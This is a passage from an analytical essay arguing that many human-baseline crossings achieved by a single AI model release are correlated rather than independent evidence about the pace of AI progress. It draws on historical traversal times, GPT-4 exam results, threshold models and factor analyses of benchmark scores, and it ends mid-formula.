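# Why many human baselines passed by one AI model are not independent evidence about the speed of AI progress

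## Human-baseline crossings and the two kinds of record

To compare artificial intelligence with human performance, researchers give an AI system and a group of people the same tasks and note the date on which the system came out ahead. A rise from a handful of such dates in one decade to dozens in the next would suggest that progress had accelerated, but the evidence is weaker if many of the dates come from one model than if they come from separately built systems, because one model's results share a cause. A chess program could only play chess, but developers now run one general model on dozens of tests, and it can pass the human score on several of them on the day of its release.

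### What counts as a crossing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A human baseline is the score recorded for a stated group of people on that benchmark, and how hard it is to pass depends largely on which group is chosen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhD-level experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, or 74% after a correction for mistakes they identified themselves, so even one group can yield two baselines. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a review of 115 human baselines, found that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance.

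A crossing is the first time any AI system scores above a given human baseline on a given benchmark, so each baseline has only one, however many models later score above it. When GPQA appeared, the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues write that leading models exceeded the expert range within roughly a year, which was the crossing. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions. That score is not a crossing, because earlier models had already passed the expert range. The same table lists OpenAI's previous model at 94.6% and a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 95.3%.

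Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle environments, is a better candidate. The foundation that runs the test reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra scored 99.9%, while no other model in OpenAI's table scores above 30.2%. The set-up matters even here, because Astra got its score with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

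Traversal time is the time AI takes in one domain to go from a lower human level to a higher one, for example from beginner to best human. Measuring it requires two crossings, one at each end of the range. Traversal speed is the share of that range covered per year, so a domain that takes ten years has a speed of a tenth of the range per year. The rise in GPQA scores from 39% to expert level does not give a traversal time, because 39% was a model's score, not that of any group of people. The same caution applies to Margondai and colleagues' finding that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years.

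A release is one publicly dated model with all the benchmark scores reported for it. What counts as a separate release is partly a convention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts variants such as "Pro" and "Flash" separately if the developer made separate performance claims for them, but treats different sizes of the same model as a single release in its analysis.

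### The older record: one system per task

The older record consists mostly of systems that could do only one task. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, published a series of case studies of this record. Each gives the dates when machines reached a low human level of performance and a high one.

The Elo rating ranks chess players by their results against one another. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 Elo as beginner level and dates the first machine there to 1957. The end point is 2006, about 49 years later, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. The computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match does not establish a higher rating. The start date is less certain, because it comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, who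 apparently gave no source, and a 2002 article has a machine above 1000 Elo as early as about 1950.

The start date for Go is even less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) reports that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, but nobody has established when they first became so. The end date is 2017. In May of that year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Crossing the human range therefore took at least 30 years, and at most 49, because the first Go program dates from 1968.

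*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts from 1998, when the video game StarCraft came out, because people who write StarCraft programs told Korzekwa in private conversations that they thought a program could beat a recent learner from the beginning. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none. Korzekwa gives the duration as about 21 years, although the two dates are 20 years apart. His table labels the range "beginner to superhuman", but he claims less in the text. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, and beating him suggests a high professional level.

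ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, is the exception. In the version of the task used here, a system gets five guesses at the category of each picture. For its lower baseline, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five untrained people, staff and friends, whose median error rate was 19%. Its upper baseline is the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet, a neural network, passed the lower baseline in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the upper one three years later, in 2015, with about 4.5%.

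Two other cases fall between these extremes. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives a time of about 38 years, and at least 33. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, gives 18 years for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker.

| Domain | Lower human level | Upper human level | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
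| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Limit hold 'em | Better than average, 1997 | Superhuman, 2015 | 18 years |
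| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years |

These ranges cover different spans of human skill. The chess figure runs from a novice to the best player in the world. The ImageNet figure runs from someone who has never tried the task to someone who has practised it for a while. Labelling images is not a popular pursuit, so nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do. The poker figure leaves out the bottom of the range.

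The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on where the range starts and ends, even within one domain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also covers ImageNet, but its "beginner" makes about twice the recorded human error and its "superhuman" system about half. By those definitions, AI crossed the range from 2013 to 2017, taking four years instead of three. Part of the gap between 49 years and three is therefore due to the width of the range rather than the speed of progress.

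The older record has these faults, but no system in it crossed a human baseline in more than one row of the table. Rybka played only chess, and AlexNet only classified images. The systems may still have shared causes, such as cheaper computing, but a delay to any one of them would not have changed the dates in the other rows.

### The newer record: one model, dozens of tests

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of results, or 34 without the six on alignment (roughly, whether the model keeps to what its users intend). The tasks range from exploiting software flaws to reading sheet music. Every row is for the same model and has the same date, whereas covering that range in the older record would have taken many systems built by many teams over many years.

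Most rows in the results table are not crossings. The table compares Astra with five other models and no human group, so a row can count as a crossing only if someone has recorded a human baseline elsewhere and no earlier system has passed it. Anyone listing a release's crossings has to check both conditions, and the list will usually be much shorter than the table.

A chart of human-baseline crossings may not show how many model releases produced them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the best model of each year on 11 benchmarks, as a percentage of the human baseline. A line crosses the baseline at 100%, and further gains add no crossings. Three benchmarks had reached or come close to the baseline since the previous edition: GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test AIME, and MMMU, which combines text and images. The plot identifies the benchmark and the year but not the model,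 so these three results could have come from three releases or from one.

Developers also decide which tests to show. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. This makes crossings harder to date, because if a test has a single published result, the crossing date may only be when someone first ran a strong model on it. An older model might also have passed the baseline if tested.

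### Twenty readings of one thermometer

Two events are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Suppose someone measures the temperature of a room by reading one thermometer twenty times. Averaging the readings removes small reading mistakes, but if the thermometer runs two degrees warm, the average will too. Twenty thermometers from different makers would have different errors, which would partly cancel. Both records contain twenty numbers, but the one from a single thermometer deserves much less confidence.

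A single model release can link many baseline crossings, much as a shared thermometer can link many temperature records. Suppose a model passes ten baselines that no system had passed before. If its developer had finished it six months later, all ten crossings would have come six months later, unless a rival's model had passed some of them first.

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the ten baselines has a 30% chance of being crossed in a given year. If the crossings are independent, the chance that all ten happen in that year is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million, and a forecaster who saw this happen would have to conclude that progress was much faster than expected. If instead all ten baselines are crossed whenever one sufficiently strong model appears, and none are crossed otherwise, the chance of all ten crossings is 30%, and seeing them should hardly change the forecaster's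 mind.

The error is easy to make when someone pools crossings from different sources, putting them into one sample and giving each the same weight. If the imaginary model's ten crossings are pooled with one from chess and one from Go, a single release supplies ten of the twelve entries.

Under the strong form of the argument, one release counts as one observation, however many baselines it passes. This is right only if all ten crossings carry the same information, so that anyone who knew of one could have predicted the other nine. Under the weak form, a release counts as far fewer observations than it has crossings, but that could still be two, three or more. Statisticians have a formula for this reduced number, which they call the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

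Astra's results count against the strong form. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1, 57.2% to 65.0%. If one overall level of ability determined every score, the same model would lead on both, apart from noise and differences in how the developers ran the tests. So each benchmark probably adds some information of its own, even when the same model takes them all.

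Neither form of the argument disputes that the crossings happened. Margondai and colleagues draw conclusions about both breadth and speed from the record, and the objection concerns only speed. Passing human baselines in medicine, mathematics and programming shows that a model's abilities are broad, which takes several tests to show. It is a mistake to also count each of those tests as a separate measurement of how fast the field is moving.

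The best-known estimate of how much to discount this evidence is a guess. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, the blogger Lizka (2026) doubts that most benchmarks are very independent, and suggests that 20 of them showing the same trend could amount to "something like 3 data points, not 20". She gives no calculation for the three, and warns at the top of the post that she has not vetted it carefully and has no real background in benchmarking or statistics. She is also discussing trends across many successive models, while the crossings here can all come from one model. Her guess fits the weak form, since three is far fewer than 20 but more than one.

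## Why one release passes many baselines at once

One trained network produces all of a release's scores, whether the questions are about law, biology or arithmetic, so a better network tends to do better on most tests at once. If several human baselines lie just above the old model's scores, the new model can pass them all on the day it comes out. How many it passes depends on the size of the improvement and where the baselines lie.

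### Thresholds on one scale

We can describe each AI model i by a single number θ_i, its latent capability, which is the unobserved quantity that supposedly drives all its benchmark scores. The human baseline on benchmark j corresponds to a threshold h_j on the same scale, the capability at which a model would match the human score. Model i beats that score if θ_i is greater than h_j, and the crossing happens on the release date of the first model to do so.

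Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is an AI model's capability, the same quantity as θ, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula turns a human score s into a threshold:

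h = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

For example, on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, an amateur score of 50% corresponds to a threshold of 2.0, and an expert score of 88% corresponds to a threshold of about 3.0.

Suppose the best existing model has a capability of 1.0 and ten human baselines lie above it. Release A comes out in January 2025 with a capability of 2.0, and release B in January 2026 with 3.0.

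| Thresholds | Crossing date | Crossing date if B is six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.9 | January 2025 (A) | January 2025 (A) |
| 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | January 2026 (B) | July 2026 (B) |
| 3.3, 3.6 | None yet | None yet |

The delay moves all six of B's crossings and neither of A's. Each release raised capability by 1.0, but A made two crossings and B made six. B made more because more baselines lie between 2.0 and 3.0 than between 1.0 and 2.0, so someone counting crossings would wrongly conclude that progress had tripled. If test-makers had recorded thirty human scores in the upper interval, B would have made thirty crossings with the same capability.

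The shared date also loses information about timing. If the developer's best internal model improved steadily over the twelve months between A and B, it would have passed the threshold at 2.1 after about five weeks and the one at 2.8 after nearly ten months, but the public record gives both the same date. If the developer had published the internal model in June 2025, at a capability of about 2.42, three of the six crossings would carry that date instead, even though the pace of research would have been the same.

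Deep Blue does not fit on this scale because it could only play chess. Its win over Kasparov brought it no closer to any threshold in Go, so a model of the older record needs a separate θ for each domain.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is too simple for general models as well. They chose it to see whether the simplest version would work, and they found exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. A release can therefore pass a coding baseline slightly above its overall level and miss an image baseline slightly below it. The threshold model still explains why crossings bunch together, but how tightly they bunch depends on how strongly benchmark scores correlate.

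### What a release's scores have in common

Much of what the scores share comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the model's exam results mainly to pretraining. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for the exams, and on multiple-choice questions the model did equally well on average before and after the later stage of training. The biology score and the law score therefore came from the same training run, with the same data and computing budget.

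The effect of a training run's computing budget on test scores can be quite predictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. If more computing raises scores this predictably, a developer that can afford a much larger training run can expect gains on many tests at once.

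Post-training, in which developers adjust the pretrained model to follow instructions and do particular kinds of work, can raise scores together on a narrower range of benchmarks. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, which could raise its scores on several office-work benchmarks without changing its score on a mathematics test. Improving one skill can also improve several others. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it attributed the model's better computer use and document reading to better general visual perception.

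Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measured Astra at 17.5% on low effort and 62.7% on maximum effort, using its standard harness. More effort did not always raise the score, since Astra got 35.2% with no reasoning effort, and the setting made little difference in the harness that preserves the model's reasoning. But OpenAI's results table for Astra gives the best score at any effort level, so allowing more effort could raise many scores in the table at once.

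Leaked test questions can raise scores without any gain in ability. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. For the exams, it scored GPT-4 with and without the questions that had appeared in training, and reported the lower score.

Leakage of test material into what models have already seen is still a problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might already have seen the older flaws, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The scores may have dropped partly because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, so the drops don't measure leakage alone.

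Scores also depend on the evaluator's set-up. OpenAI originally reported a score of 64.7% for its model GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer from screenshots. The same model scored 74.0% with a new option that kept the screenshots at their original resolution. The human score is 72.4%, so a change in image handling moved an existing model past the human baseline. A developer that uses one improved set-up for a whole release can gain on every benchmark that relies on screenshots.

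Finally, one decision about when to publish sets the date for every baseline that a release passes. In April 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of Claude Mythos Preview and stated that it had not released the model. The results became public that month because Anthropic chose to publish them then.

### Errors that a release's crossings share

Leaks and generous set-ups can produce several false crossings together. To see how, write a model's apparent capability on a benchmark as the sum of three parts:

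apparent capability = θ_i + e_i + u_ij

e_i is an error that affects all of the release's scores, and u_ij is an error on benchmark j alone. In the worked example, suppose B's true capability is 2.3 and leaked questions add 0.7 on every benchmark. B still appears to reach 3.0 and make six crossings, but only those at 2.1 and 2.2 are real. The other four all result from the leak. Averaging over more benchmarks would not remove e_i, because every score contains it.

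Real leaks are less uniform than this, because some tests are newer or better protected than others. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes other sources of error. It is a reply to a *Nature* headline about models matching or beating people on a range of benchmarks. A model may have trained on questions that closely resemble the test, even if it never saw the test itself. This can easily affect many benchmarks at once, since all the scores depend on the same training data. A model may also exploit an accidental clue. One system that classified photographs of skin cancer relied on rulers, which appeared more often beside malignant growths. A clue like that is specific to one test and so is closer to a u error, although Mitchell thinks large language models may be unusually good at finding such clues.

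A weak human comparison group lowers the threshold instead of raising the model's score. If the same careless volunteers supplied the human scores for five benchmarks, all five thresholds would be too low, and the next good model would probably pass them at once.

Whether a model has passed the human baseline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, depends on which group of people sets the baseline. Ethan Mollick's *Superhuman?* (2024) gives human scores of 35% for non-specialists and 90% for experts in their own fields. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far above the non-specialist baseline but below the expert one. GPT-3.5 had already scored 70.0%, so GPT-4 was not the first model to pass the non-specialist baseline.

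### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on 34 exams or parts of exams, alongside those of GPT-3.5. For 26 of them, it estimated what share of human test-takers each model had beaten. If the baseline is the median test-taker, GPT-4 was clearly above it on 20 of the 26. GPT-3.5 had already been above it on 12 of those 20, so more than half of GPT-4's wins over the median were not new.

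The table lists the six exams on which GPT-4 was clearly the first of the two models to pass the median, two uncertain cases, and two exams on which GPT-3.5 had already passed it.

| Baseline: median score on | Who the humans were | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Had GPT-3.5 already passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | People seeking to practise law | About 10th | About 90th (disputed) | No |
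| LSAT | Law school applicants | About 40th | About 88th | No |
| GRE Quantitative | Graduate school applicants | About 25th | About 80th | No |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, 2020 | School-age semifinalists | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th | No |
| AP Chemistry | High school students | 22nd–46th | 71st–88th | No |
| AP Macroeconomics | High school students | 33rd–48th | 84th–100th | No |
| AP Physics 2 | High school students | 30th–66th | 66th–84th | Unclear |
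| AP Statistics | High school students | 40th–63rd | 85th–100th | Unclear |
| SAT Math | College applicants | About 70th | About 89th | Yes |
| GRE Verbal | Graduate school applicants | About 63rd | About 99th | Yes |

The ranges arise because AP exams have only five grades, and many students share each one. On two other exams, AP Calculus BC and the AMC 12 mathematics contest, GPT-4's own range includes the median. GPT-4 therefore passed between six and ten medians that GPT-3.5 had not. The number that GPT-4 was the first model to pass could be lower if another company's model had already passed some of them, because OpenAI compared only its own models on the exams.

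The list of crossings depends on the baseline. Setting the human level at the 90th percentile, for example, adds GRE Verbal and removes the LSAT.

The bar exam drew the most attention, and there is separate evidence that the previous model fell short of the human level on it. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) describes 107 practice runs of the multiple-choice part, in which that model trailed human test-takers by about 17% on average. About three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth of test-takers.

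That percentile was soon disputed. It fits results from February sittings, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Mollick cites a reassessment that puts GPT-4 at the 69th percentile overall and at the 48th among those who passed. On those figures, the bar exam counts as a crossing if the baseline is the median candidate, but not if it is the median candidate who passed.

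GPT-4 did not improve on every test. It stayed at about the 54th percentile on GRE Writing, got the same low grades as GPT-3.5 on two AP English exams, and remained below the 5th percentile in competitive programming on Codeforces. The coarse AP grades could hide a small gain in English. Even so, these uneven gains, like Astra's results, are a reason not to treat a release as a single observation.

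### GPT-5.4, March 2026

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4, its flagship model at the time, compares the model with people on OSWorld-Verified and on GDPval, which consists of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. The announcement also reports results on GPQA Diamond, but the expert baseline for that benchmark comes from another source.

| Baseline | Who the humans were | GPT-5.4 | Had an earlier model already passed it? |
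|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, 72.4% | People operating a desktop computer; the main text does not describe them further | 75.0% | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 with 72.7% |
| GDPval, matching or beating professionals half the time | Industry professionals | 83.0% | Yes, GPT-5.2 with 70.9% |
| GPQA, 65% or 74% after correction | PhD-level experts | 92.8% on the Diamond subset | Yes, GPT-5.2 with 92.4% among others |

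None of these results was the first to pass its human baseline. OpenAI was right that GPT-5.4 surpassed the human score on OSWorld-Verified, but heise online's *GPT-5.4* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had passed it first, by 0.3 percentage points. A margin that small is weak evidence of which model was better, because screenshot resolution alone changed GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 9.3 points.

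The GDPval comparison has a similar weakness. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. It also counts ties as successes, which makes a 50% score a lenient threshold, and GPT-5.2 had already scored well above 50%.

When GPT-4 was released, there were still many human exams that its predecessor had not passed. By 2026 the leading models had already passed many of the familiar human baselines, so the remaining baselines came from harder tests or stronger comparison groups.

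Claude Mythos Preview is probably one example. Using software tools, it correctly answered 89.0% of the questions about figures from biology papers in LAB-Bench FigQA, compared with 77.0% for human experts. According to *Section 6*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's account of the model, Anthropic re-tested its earlier models under the same new set-up, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.1% with tools. The re-test makes it less likely that the new set-up alone explains why Mythos Preview passed the experts, although another company's model may have passed them earlier.

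The human baseline that Astra passed on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a better-documented group. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out people who didn't complete the level makes the baseline harder to beat.

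## How closely benchmark scores move together

Correlations between benchmark scores measure how well a model's score on one test predicts its scores on others. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it still works if the scores on one test are bunched near 100%.

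### Pairs of benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the second about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. A coding score is therefore nearly as good a guide to a mathematics score as to another coding score. (Epoch's notes on its method give these two medians the other way round and count 15 benchmarks, but only this order fits its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

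Some of these correlations are based on very few models, because Epoch required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. Five models ranked at random on two tests would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median is more reliable than any single pair, but the same few models often appear in many pairs.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used more uniform data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model itself under one set-up, so differences between developers' test conditions don't affect the scores. The main sample has 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and they correlated with the academic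 tests almost as strongly as with one another.

### One large shared dimension

Correlations describe two benchmarks at a time. To summarise all of them at once, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few underlying quantities that could reproduce most of it. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

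z_ij = λ_j g_i + ε_ij

Here z_ij is model i's score on benchmark j, rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread. The shared factor g_i is the model's general level, and the loading λ_j measures how closely benchmark j follows it. The remainder, ε_ij, is specific to benchmark j and includes noise. Principal component analysis has no such remainder. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the method treats all variation as shared, even variation that comes from the format of one benchmark's questions.

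*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, also using data from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis, which discards any factor no larger than those found in a same-shaped table of random numbers, left only one factor. That factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

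The 75% figure overlaps with the pairwise results. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and the factor's share of total variance is the average squared loading. A share of 75% therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.75, close to Epoch's median. The other quarter of the variance is noise or specific to single benchmarks.

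Earlier studies found the same pattern in older models. Zhu reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that rose with model size. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, in 29 models on 27 tasks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components of benchmark scores to predict performance on other tasks.

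In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) also try to predict benchmark scores. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026, which filled 23.3% of the table of models and benchmarks. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them with methods that allowed one, two or more dimensions. The error was smallest with two dimensions, so they call the table effectively "rank-2". Their final predictor, BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores.

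One test of BenchPress resembles the arrival of a new release. For each of 27 models, BenchPress used only five of the model's scores and data from before its release to predict the rest of its scores. The median error was 4.8 points. A few scores from a new model can therefore be used to predict the others fairly closely, but often not closely enough to tell whether it passed a particular baseline. For example, GPT-5.4 exceeded the human score on OSWorld-Verified by only 2.6 points, which is less than the median error.

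Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two dimensions explain more than 90% of the variation between models. That figure is weaker evidence because it comes from small parts of the table with no missing scores. The part with the most benchmarks has 13 of them but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so it is not very surprising that two dimensions cover most of the variation. The part with the most models has 42 of them but only four benchmarks.

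The first component is smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where it captured about half the variance. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates from similar entries. The variety of the benchmarks, which include video, computer control and a factory-building game, may partly explain the smaller component.

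| Source | Data | Method | Share of total variance in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Four complete parts of a larger table, with 6 to 42 models and 4 to 13 benchmarks | Principal components | 78% to 90% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023, with gaps filled by estimates | Principal components | About half |

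The data behind these four results partly overlap. Zhu used the same leaderboard as Haznitrama and colleagues, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some of their scores from Epoch.

### What the first dimension leaves out

Epoch's second component gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer control, and negative weight to tests of video, vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest are all OpenAI's, so the post calls it "Claudiness". The component is borderline under parallel analysis, which compares it with what random data would produce, and the post treats it as weak evidence.

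The second dimension that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found gives some support to Epoch's finding. Four of the five models that score highest on it are Claude models, and competition mathematics is again at the opposite end. But tests of agentic web search are also at that end, whereas the Claude models in Epoch's analysis did well on most agent tasks. Several benchmarks at that end are also recent, so the age of the tests may explain part of the pattern.

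Epoch uses Claudiness to discuss why one dimension dominates. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so any improvement helps everywhere. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the contingent case, ten human baselines passed by one release may reflect ten pieces of work, some of which the developer could have skipped. The ten results would still share a release date, but each would give some information about progress in its own field. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

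In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the number and arrangement of factors more directly. They used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and compared six arrangements across six benchmarks. For each arrangement, they measured the error in reproducing the observed correlations. They also measured how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones in held-back data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

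A model with a single general factor had an error of 0.06 and scored 0.90 on the held-back answers. A model with a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark scored 0.95 but had a larger error of 0.09. Hardy and colleagues preferred a model that combines a general factor with a smaller one for each benchmark, which had an error of 0.05 and scored 0.95. A more flexible version reduced the error to 0.04 but scored only 0.77 on the held-back answers, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns in the data.

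The general factor in this analysis rises steadily with model size, but some of the benchmark factors respond to other things. The factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, depends mainly on how developers tune a model after pretraining, and size has no clear effect on it. Tuning associated with better results on this factor tends to be associated with worse results on the factor for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. A developer could therefore pass a human baseline on an instruction-following test by tuning an existing model. Passing it this way would be fairly independent of the developer's other results, but it would not show that general ability had grown faster.

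Averaging a benchmark's questions into one score can also hide links between individual questions. Hardy and colleagues found that even their best arrangements left some of these links unexplained, including some between questions from MuSR and IFEval. They take this as a sign that models share behaviours unrelated to what the benchmarks are meant to measure.

Scores on a test unlike the usual ones may also be only weakly related to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models several tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but picture puzzles known as Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the high correlations among popular benchmarks may not extend to every task.

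Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, show a similar mixture. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model with two harnesses. One shared factor explained most of the variation. When they picked 12 informative benchmarks one at a time, each of the remaining 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. A correlation of 0.7 is a generous standard for calling a benchmark redundant, because it leaves about half the variance in the rankings unexplained. The eight models also range from small, cheap ones to flagships, and that spread by itself tends to make benchmarks agree.

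Some benchmarks, including FinanceAgent and LAB-Bench, were hard to predict from the others. Claude Mythos Preview scored above human experts on LAB-Bench's questions about biology figures. If scores on those questions are also hard to predict from other benchmarks, passing that human baseline is more independent evidence than passing most others.

Shi and colleagues found that systems usually ranked in almost the same order on three of a benchmark's tasks as on the whole benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.75 on CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied.

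Whether the extra dimensions are large enough to matter depends on the use. Zhu left out each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either one factor or three. With linear methods, three factors did better, but they reduced the mean squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where the variance of a benchmark's scores is 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. There is also no agreed number of dimensions. Zhu's parallel analysis kept one factor, while Maimon and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhu summarises, used a more permissive rule and found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

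### The common trend

All these correlations share a weakness as evidence about crossings. Newer models are better than older ones on almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate strongly if the sample runs from old models to new ones. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the later model higher.

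To judge the speed of progress from when models pass human baselines, we need to know whether benchmark scores depart from their trends together. If they do, a model that is ahead of the trend passes all of its baselines early, and averaging over them does not remove the shared error.

A standard formula shows how much of a correlation the calendar could produce. Let r be the correlation between two benchmarks, and suppose that each has a correlation r_t with release date. The correlation that remains after removing a straight-line trend is:

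(r − r_t²) / (1 − r_t²)

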